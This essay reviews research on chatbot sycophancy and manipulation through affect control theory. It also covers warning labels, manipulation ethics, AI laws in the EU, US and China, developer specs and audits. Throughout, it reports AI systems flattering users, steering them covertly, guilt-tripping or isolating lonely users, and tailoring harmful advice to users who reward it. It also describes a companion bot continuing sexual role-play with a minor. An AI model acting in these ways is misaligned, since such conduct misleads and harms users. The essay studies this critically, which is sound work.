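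However, people can detect sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring it, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. With a difference that large, one person's rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than another person's rating of a less sycophantic one about 95 per cent of the time. So people can tell that a chatbot is being agreeable, but they seem to miss that this makes it a poor judge of their situation.

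Users can miss a chatbot's sycophancy even when it harms their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one of them highly sycophantic. Students achieved about 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5 per cent with the sycophantic one. Most of them didn't detect the excessive sycophancy. The study is small and concerns programming, where mistakes are easier to spot than in someone's view of themselves.

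Some users notice for themselves, and not all of them mind. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5 per cent expressed serious concern, for example that it validated harmful thoughts. About 10 per cent were positive, and some users compared it to psychotherapy techniques. These figures come from people who had already noticed the sycophancy, so they don't measure how many users notice it.

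### Can people detect a hidden aim?

Users can notice a chatbot's manner more easily than they can work out its goal. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults a companion chatbot called Day to talk to for a month. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the researchers revealed only in an interview at the end.

Participants often felt the steering without being told about it. When Day kept asking how something had made them feel, some felt "pushed". When it announced that it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over. This fits the theory's claim that people sense behaviour that is out of place. When participants learned Day's actual goals, some felt more in control and others felt disenchanted. Those goals concerned how to run a conversation. A goal of keeping someone subscribed might be easier to hide, because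 a chatbot could pursue it entirely by being good company.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a companion hints that they will miss something. His team's experiment is less clear, because people who read the hint rated it as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, although they didn't hold it against the app. But they were reading someone else's conversation with a rating scale in front of them, and a person in the middle of a chat may not think about whether the hint is manipulative.

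Noticing an intention to manipulate seems to help users resist it. The HBS AI Institute (2026), announcing a talk by De Freitas, describes a finding that curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive such an intention.

### Does it help to know?

Recognising sycophancy may protect users less than recognising a trick. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the sycophantic model from Cheng's experiments. One group saw a banner above the chat stating that the chatbot was AI. A second group's banner stated that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third group's added that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing. A fourth group saw no banner.

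Stating that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. This isn't surprising, because few people doubt that they're talking to AI, according to Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology and spoke to Karpas. Cheng's team had already found that advice influenced people's judgements just as much when they thought it came from AI as when they thought it came from a person, although they trusted the AI less.

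The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their sense that it was objective by 0.11. But their belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 to 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant, and they were no more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

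The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. The drops in perceived objectivity (0.11) and feeling right (0.09) are nearly the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any benefit below 0.15 as too small to matter, but for feeling right the data are compatible with a benefit of up to about 0.2. The experiment therefore rules out a large protective effect but not a small one. The margin of error in Cheng's live experiment implies that sycophancy, compared with criticism, made people feel more in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Even a benefit of 0.2 from the warnings would undo only about a third of that.

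Neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, which a warning aimed at people's reasoning doesn't change. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) describe the same difference between what people feel and what they know, citing research in which schoolchildren called ChatGPT "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Affect control theory offers another reason why the warnings had little effect. A warning should change how people react to praise only if it changes who they think is praising them, and people who trust the chatbot slightly less still see it as much like a sympathetic adviser.

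Knowing how a chatbot flatters may not protect users either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a perfectly rational user who tries to work out both the truth and how sycophantic the chatbot is. Even when this user fully knows the chatbot's strategy, sycophancy can raise the average probability that they end up deluded. Real users are less rational, and some don't want protection. The same paper quotes a participant in an earlier study who thought a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

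### Has anyone measured how users' views of themselves change?

The most direct test would be to ask people how good, powerful and lively they feel they are, before and after they talk to an assistant. No known study has done this. *InnerPond* (2026), a paper on using AI for introspection, cites a paper titled *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. That title suggests that users can take on a chatbot's character, which would be a closely related effect. But a chatbot could change users by example in this way without confirming or contradicting how they see themselves.

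Two of the studies described above asked people to compare themselves with others, and their results conflict. Rathje and colleagues found that a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot inflated people's self-ratings, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant change after three weeks. This may be because flattery changes people's momentary impression of themselves but not their underlying sentiment. The studies' different topics and comparison groups could also explain the conflict on their own. Both studies measured something close to evaluation, but neither measured potency, so they would not have detected whether a chatbot made people feel helpless while being kind to them.

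The lack of change over three weeks isn't strong evidence that self-sentiments are safe. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each conversation replaces 1 per cent of someone's self-sentiment with their current feeling about themselves, and that flattery keeps this feeling one point higher. After 12 conversations, their self-sentiment would have risen by about 0.11 points. Heise's estimates imply that a single rating typically differs from a person's settled feeling by around 1.4 points, so with about 340 people in each group, as in the three-week trial, the standard error of the difference between two groups would also be about 0.11 points. A trial of that size would usually miss such a change, but the effect could add up for someone who talked to an assistant every day for a year.

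Confirmation can also go undetected in an average. If a chatbot confirmed everyone's identity, people who think well of themselves and people who feel like failures would both keep those views, so the average self-rating wouldn't move. Any harm would come from preventing a change, such as when a student who might have recovered her confidence after an exam never does.

Some evidence suggests that people value being recognised in this way. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied people who used AI to reframe negative stories about their own lives. When the new version closely matched their existing perspective, they experienced the AI as a mirror and found it validating. The paper distinguishes this from sycophancy, because a good reframing fits a person's values without agreeing with their negative thoughts. An assistant might do this for Ana by recognising how much she cared about her studies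 while disputing that she was useless at exams. That would confirm her identity as a student and undermine her identity as a failure, but these two effects couldn't be separated using a questionnaire that asked only whether she felt understood.

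## When is confirming a user's identity manipulation, and what do current rules forbid?

People routinely confirm one another's identities. A student who raises a hand treats the person at the front of the room as a teacher, and a shop assistant who offers help treats whoever walked in as a customer. So a chatbot that confirms how a user feels about themselves isn't doing wrong by that fact alone. Philosophers disagree about what else would have to be true for it to be wrong.

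### What makes influence manipulative

One definition, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), is that manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The emphasis on covertness fits the worry about affect control theory well, since treatment that keeps deflection low is hard to notice. But some manipulation is done openly, as when a companion app makes a user feel guilty by answering a goodbye with "I exist solely for you."

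The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), instead judges an influence by whether it sufficiently engages people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By this test, the guilt trip counts as manipulation. A warm tone of voice could also count, since nobody stops to deliberate about it, so the test's scope depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of the standards the manipulator accepts, so someone who sincerely gives bad advice is mistaken but not manipulative. Noggle's account suits identity confirmation because people's feelings about themselves can also be more or less justified. Ana, the student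 who failed one exam, has little reason to feel like a failure.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts intentionally, whether it acts covertly and whether it causes harm. The paper proposes that a system manipulates when it behaves as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone.

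In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) judge conversational AI by whether it treats users with respect. They describe manipulation as persuading users to do things "they may not have wanted to", and count it among the harms a conversation can cause, along with condescension and small slights that gradually damage someone's self-image. They argue that respectful treatment supports a person's need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. By this standard, which identity a chatbot confirms matters as much as whether the user notices.

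### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

If manipulation requires an intention, a chatbot without intentions can't manipulate anyone. Its developer might still manipulate people through it, as a con artist does with a forged letter, but this explanation doesn't cover a chatbot whose developer meant no harm.

Carroll and colleagues ask whether treating the system as though it had a purpose helps to explain and predict its behaviour, so they don't have to settle what goes on inside it. One can test this by changing the rewards for the behaviour. In the earlier experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in the few simulated users who rewarded it and gave the rest appropriate advice, which looks a good deal like intent.

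The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is a harder example. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Training therefore gave the model an incentive to please users, but a model that flatters nearly everyone may only have learned a habit, and the flattery alone doesn't show that it was pursuing a goal.

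The philosopher Michael Klenk offers another way to deal with missing intentions in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022). He argues that manipulators are careless, in that they aim for an effect and disregard whether their method gives the other person good reasons. This account fits training on approval fairly well, because a thumbs-up earns the same reward whether the reply was informative or merely pleasant. But it still requires something that aims for an effect, so it only reduces the problem.

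A developer also can't claim ignorance of sycophancy once it has measured the behaviour in its own model, even if it never wanted it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes OpenAI's admission that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". But by May 2026, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted its figures, Anthropic was reporting sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

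### Four cases

The table applies four of the accounts to cases that differ in who benefits and in what the user can understand.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassed judgment | Faulty mental state | Incentive, intent and covertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor treats a struggling student as capable | No, if its purpose is open | No, if it offers evidence | No, if its designers think it is true | No, if its reward is learning |
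| A dementia aid matches a patient's former occupation | Yes, unless the patient agreed earlier | Partly | Only if it encourages a false belief | Depends on what it is rewarded for |
| A companion confirms a lonely user as unlovable except to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if longer use earns it more |
| An assistant trained for approval flatters by accident | No, without intent | Often | No, without intent | Yes, if it acts as though seeking approval |

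The tutor is altercasting Ana as a capable student. If she feels like a failure, this conflicts with how she sees herself and raises deflection, whereas agreeing with her would keep it low. The affect control principle therefore doesn't distinguish good treatment from bad, and in this case following it would lead to the worse reply. For Noggle, whether the tutor is manipulating Ana depends on whether its designers believe she is as capable as it implies. A company that had its tutor call every student promising to get them to renew their subscriptions would be manipulating even the students who deserved the praise.

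The accounts differ most on the dementia aid. Suppose it speaks to a retired surgeon with the deference surgeons are used to. The patient probably can't follow an explanation of why it does this, so the influence stays hidden however honest the designers are. Yet someone with a severely impaired memory may exercise more judgment when a prompt feels familiar than when it feels like an order from a stranger. The aid would fare well under Alberts and colleagues' standard, since it supports the patient's sense of competence.

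Much would depend, though, on whether the aid matched only the tone. Telling the patient to scrub because an operation is about to start would create a false belief, which would count against the aid on Noggle's account. If the patient had agreed early in the illness, that would partly address the worry about secrecy, but the patient's identity may have changed since.

The companion's conduct is wrong under all four accounts, but it is hard to describe. The lonely user already feels unlovable, so the companion may only be keeping an old belief from being corrected, not introducing a new one. Definitions based on changing someone's mind don't easily cover this. The companion also doesn't obviously make users do something they don't want to do, because they want to stay. Part of the harm is that the user doesn't do other things, such as call a friend.

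The disagreement over an assistant that flatters users unintentionally is as much about the definition of "manipulation" as about ethics. Someone who reserves the word for intentional acts can still call the assistant harmful and its developer negligent. The definition matters more in law, where a rule against manipulation may not cover negligence.

### Using the theory to make chatbots safer

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, 2026, JMIR AI) argues for building affect control theory into chatbots. In the first of its two proposals, a language model writes several candidate replies, a program calculates the deflection of each, and the chatbot avoids any reply whose deflection is above a threshold. The equations are public, so outsiders could inspect the rule, and a developer could use different dictionaries for different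 cultures.

Campos-Castillo's main example concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who told a Character.ai chatbot his age during a sexual role-play. The chatbot acknowledged his age and continued. Deflection is low when the identities in a sexual interaction are girlfriend and boyfriend, but it should be high when they are girlfriend and child, so the filter would block the reply before the user saw it.

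This filter would help block replies that treat users as very different people from who they are, provided the program updates a user's identity when it learns a fact such as their age. It would not protect the lonely user, because a reply confirming that he is unlovable fits his identity and would pass. A single threshold would also produce some odd decisions. If it were set at 10, the filter would stop the priest in Kelly's experiment from forgiving the murderer but let the plumber inject the physician.

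The second proposal concerns reminders that a chatbot is an AI. To a user in a romantic role-play, "girlfriend" and "AI" may clash, and a sudden reminder could be distressing. Campos-Castillo suggests that the chatbot might instead move gradually from girlfriend to friend, then personal assistant, and finally AI. According to reports the paper cites, Setzer died by suicide shortly after his chatbot "girlfriend" asked him to "come home" to it. Campos-Castillo infers that he already knew it was an AI, so knowing may not have protected him. The role of deflection in such a death is conjecture, and Campos-Castillo proposes research on gentler transitions but reports none.

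The gradual retreat keeps deflection low in the same way as altercasting in small steps. Its kind purpose doesn't make it less covert, but a chatbot could tell the user at the start that it will become less intimate. That would make the retreat somewhat less smooth but let the user consent to it.

Campos-Castillo also draws on power-dependence theory, in which people depend more on a source of something they value when they have fewer alternatives. A companion could therefore reduce users' dependence by teaching social skills or suggesting local groups, which is the opposite of telling them that nobody else could love them. It could do this without estimating anyone's EPA profile.

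The paper acknowledges some difficulties. Somebody has to decide whose sentiments count as the norm, and many of the existing ratings come from college students, although the most urgent examples involve children. Its claim that replies informed by the theory have already proved more appropriate to the situation than ChatGPT's is less cautious. The AvataRena life coach did score better in such a comparison, but the comparison used the same measure the coach was built to improve.

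### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

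It would be hard to show that quiet identity confirmation meets all of these conditions. If a chatbot keeps Ana feeling like a failure, she may carry on as before, and a lawyer would struggle to identify a decision she would otherwise have made differently. The case is stronger for the lonely user if he renews a subscription or drops his friends. The Act's recitals include harm that accumulates over time, which helps the argument for a violation, but the small effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks would hardly count as significant harm to any one person.

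Intent is less of an obstacle than the word "purposefully" suggests. The recitals state that a company need not intend the harm, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that systems can learn manipulative techniques from their training, including from human feedback. A system that flatters users unintentionally isn't automatically exempt, though its provider could still argue that flattery is not a manipulative technique or that nobody suffered significant harm.

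A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but has no condition about informed decisions. That makes it a better fit for people with dementia, who may have little ability to make an informed decision. The recitals protect lawful medical treatment given with the consent of patients or their representatives, so the ban shouldn't cover a well-run dementia aid. Loneliness isn't listed, and it's unclear whether it could count as a specific social situation.

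The Act also prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. However, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces or voices, so it doesn't apply to a tutor that infers students' emotions from typed messages. The handwashing system's camera might well collect biometric data, but the ban doesn't cover it because it is used in a bathroom rather than a workplace or school.

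Another gap between the law and the theory is that the Act's recitals give examples of emotions, such as sadness and shame, whereas "failure" is an identity. In affect control theory, a program that has estimated someone's identity can calculate their likely emotion after any event. A rule that covered only this calculation, and not the estimate of identity, would miss most of the inference.

#### Companion laws in the United States

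New York and California passed two of the first American laws on companion chatbots. New York's law covers systems that simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship". Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long session. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It requires a similar safety procedure, a notice that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might think it is, and extra protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors.

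The lonely user's companion could comply with both laws by announcing every three hours that it is an AI, and still agree with him in between that nobody else would have him. Few users mistake a companion for a human, which is the error these notices address, and a similar banner had no detectable effect in the experiment on warning labels. An early version of the California bill addressed the problem more directly by requiring operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

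*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares the American laws with China's draft rules, describes the American approach as a procedural defence of individual choice, in which users decide what kind of relationship they want with a machine and the law intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm. That is a fair description of these two acts, but American consumer law may reach somewhat further. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) quotes a Federal Trade Commission attorney who warned companies about exploiting "unearned human trust" and mentioned earlier cases over designs that tricked people into harmful choices. The attorney also noted that many of the concerns lie outside the agency's authority.

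#### China's rules on human-like services

Five Chinese agencies published the Interim Measures on these services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks the authorities identified. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats "anthropomorphic inducement" as the central risk in the rules. This concept is closer to the mechanism in affect control theory than anything in the American laws, because it concerns what a human-like manner leads people to feel and do.

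The rules cover "sustained emotional interaction", as the state news agency Xinhua (2026) words it in English. They exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, so they would not cover Ana's tutor even if it affected how she felt about herself more than any companion did. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because the same user may ask it for a spreadsheet formula and then for comfort.

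Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. These requirements would probably cover the lonely user eventually, but they might not cover someone who feels mildly worthless for a year, talks to the companion for 20 minutes a day and never has a crisis.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) find similar gaps and criticise the Measures for loose definitions and for classifying vulnerable people by a single standard. They propose taking users' mental condition into account and assessing risks before a service is released. The first proposal would help someone like the lonely user, but the provider would have to know much more about him.

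### What developers ask of their own models

Developers' documents go further than the laws but are much harder to enforce. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment to benefit users rather than pursue revenue or time on the site that does them no good. That commitment would rule out the companion's incentive to isolate its user.

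The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The model should also approach questions objectively by default, and shouldn't take a side just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Accidental flattery clearly falls short of this, and so does quietly confirming an unflattering identity if it leaves Ana less able to act.

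The Spec also discourages overcorrecting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising models that optimise for "immediate approval" and another criticising a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". So the model may not agree that Ana is useless at exams to please her, or secretly try to make her more confident. It can point out things she has overlooked and help her think, while leaving the conclusion to her.

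Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Ana's case is hard because "That sounds miserable, and you worked so hard" acknowledges her feelings but, depending on her mood, could also confirm that hard work is wasted on her.

If a model has memory, an identity it infers on a user's bad evening could shape months of replies. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. It should also answer questions about how it used personal context fully and accurately. Applied to identities, these rules would forbid a model from recording Ana as a "failure" because of one message.

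Two features of the new Spec could still allow a model to confirm a user's identity without the user noticing. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as asking the model to work in personal context silently or naturally where possible, so users who never ask may never learn how it has adapted to them. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style rules and wants style to follow people's preferences. In affect control theory, though, people tell each other who they are in large part through style. A user who likes being treated as helpless could get that tone without the model stating anything false.

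Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses some of this. It treats influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or if the person would be upset to find out about it. The tutor passes this test, but the companion doesn't. The test works less well for an accidental flatterer, which may be unable to describe its influence accurately.

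All these documents describe aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users even though an earlier Spec already discouraged flattery.

### Safeguards and their privacy cost

An auditor could use affect control theory to measure what the rules leave vague. The auditor could ask users how good, powerful and lively they feel, then estimate from the assistant's replies how good, powerful and lively it treats them as being. Plotting the assistant's treatment of users against their self-ratings would distinguish confirmation from flattery. Suppose that on evaluation, the "how good" scale, one user's self-rating is -1.5 and another's is 1.5. An assistant that treats them as -1.5 and 1.5 is confirming both, and the line through the points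 has a slope of 1. An assistant that treats both as 2.5 is flattering them, and the slope is 0.

Random errors in people's self-ratings would make the slope look too small. If those errors varied as much as people's true feelings, a slope of 1 would look like 0.5, and an assistant that confirms users' identities would seem to be partly flattering them. Asking each person several times would reduce the problem.

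Repeating the survey over months would show whether users' feelings about themselves had changed. With single ratings as noisy as Heise's, an auditor would need about 3,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. A large developer could manage that easily, but an outside researcher usually couldn't, which is a reason to require developers to run such audits or give researchers access. The audit should report potency separately, because an assistant can make people feel both liked and helpless. It should also report separately on people who began with a low opinion of themselves, because an overall average could hide that they never recovered.

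A designer could also change which identity the program confirms, without changing the equations. BayesAct penalises deflection from the identity it has inferred. If Ana seems to feel like a failure, treating her as one adds no penalty on evaluation, while treating her as a capable student adds 9 points. If the program measured deflection from an identity Ana had chosen for herself, such as student, the two penalties would swap. But some people would choose badly, and a user who wanted to be treated as a prophet would be asking the program to penalise honesty.

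Users could check the program's guesses if it showed them the identity it had inferred and let them correct it. This is straightforward for BayesAct, which stores an explicit estimate, but a trained assistant may have no such estimate to show. The models in Deas and McKeown's study gave inconsistent reports of their impressions, so an accurate display would need tools that examine the model's internal activity as well as its output.

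The audits would require collecting more information about how users feel. A record of when a person feels weak or worthless would be very useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them, including the company being audited. China's rules contain the same tension, since they require providers to look for emotional distress and also to give users full control of their data.

Simulated users would avoid the privacy problem, but they react as their designers specify, so they can show how an assistant treats people but not how people change. Paid volunteers could rate themselves on three scales without handing over their conversations, but the auditor then couldn't check what the assistant said. Keeping only group averages also helps protect privacy, but people who felt like failures at the start need a separate average, so someone has to record who they were, at least until the audit ends.
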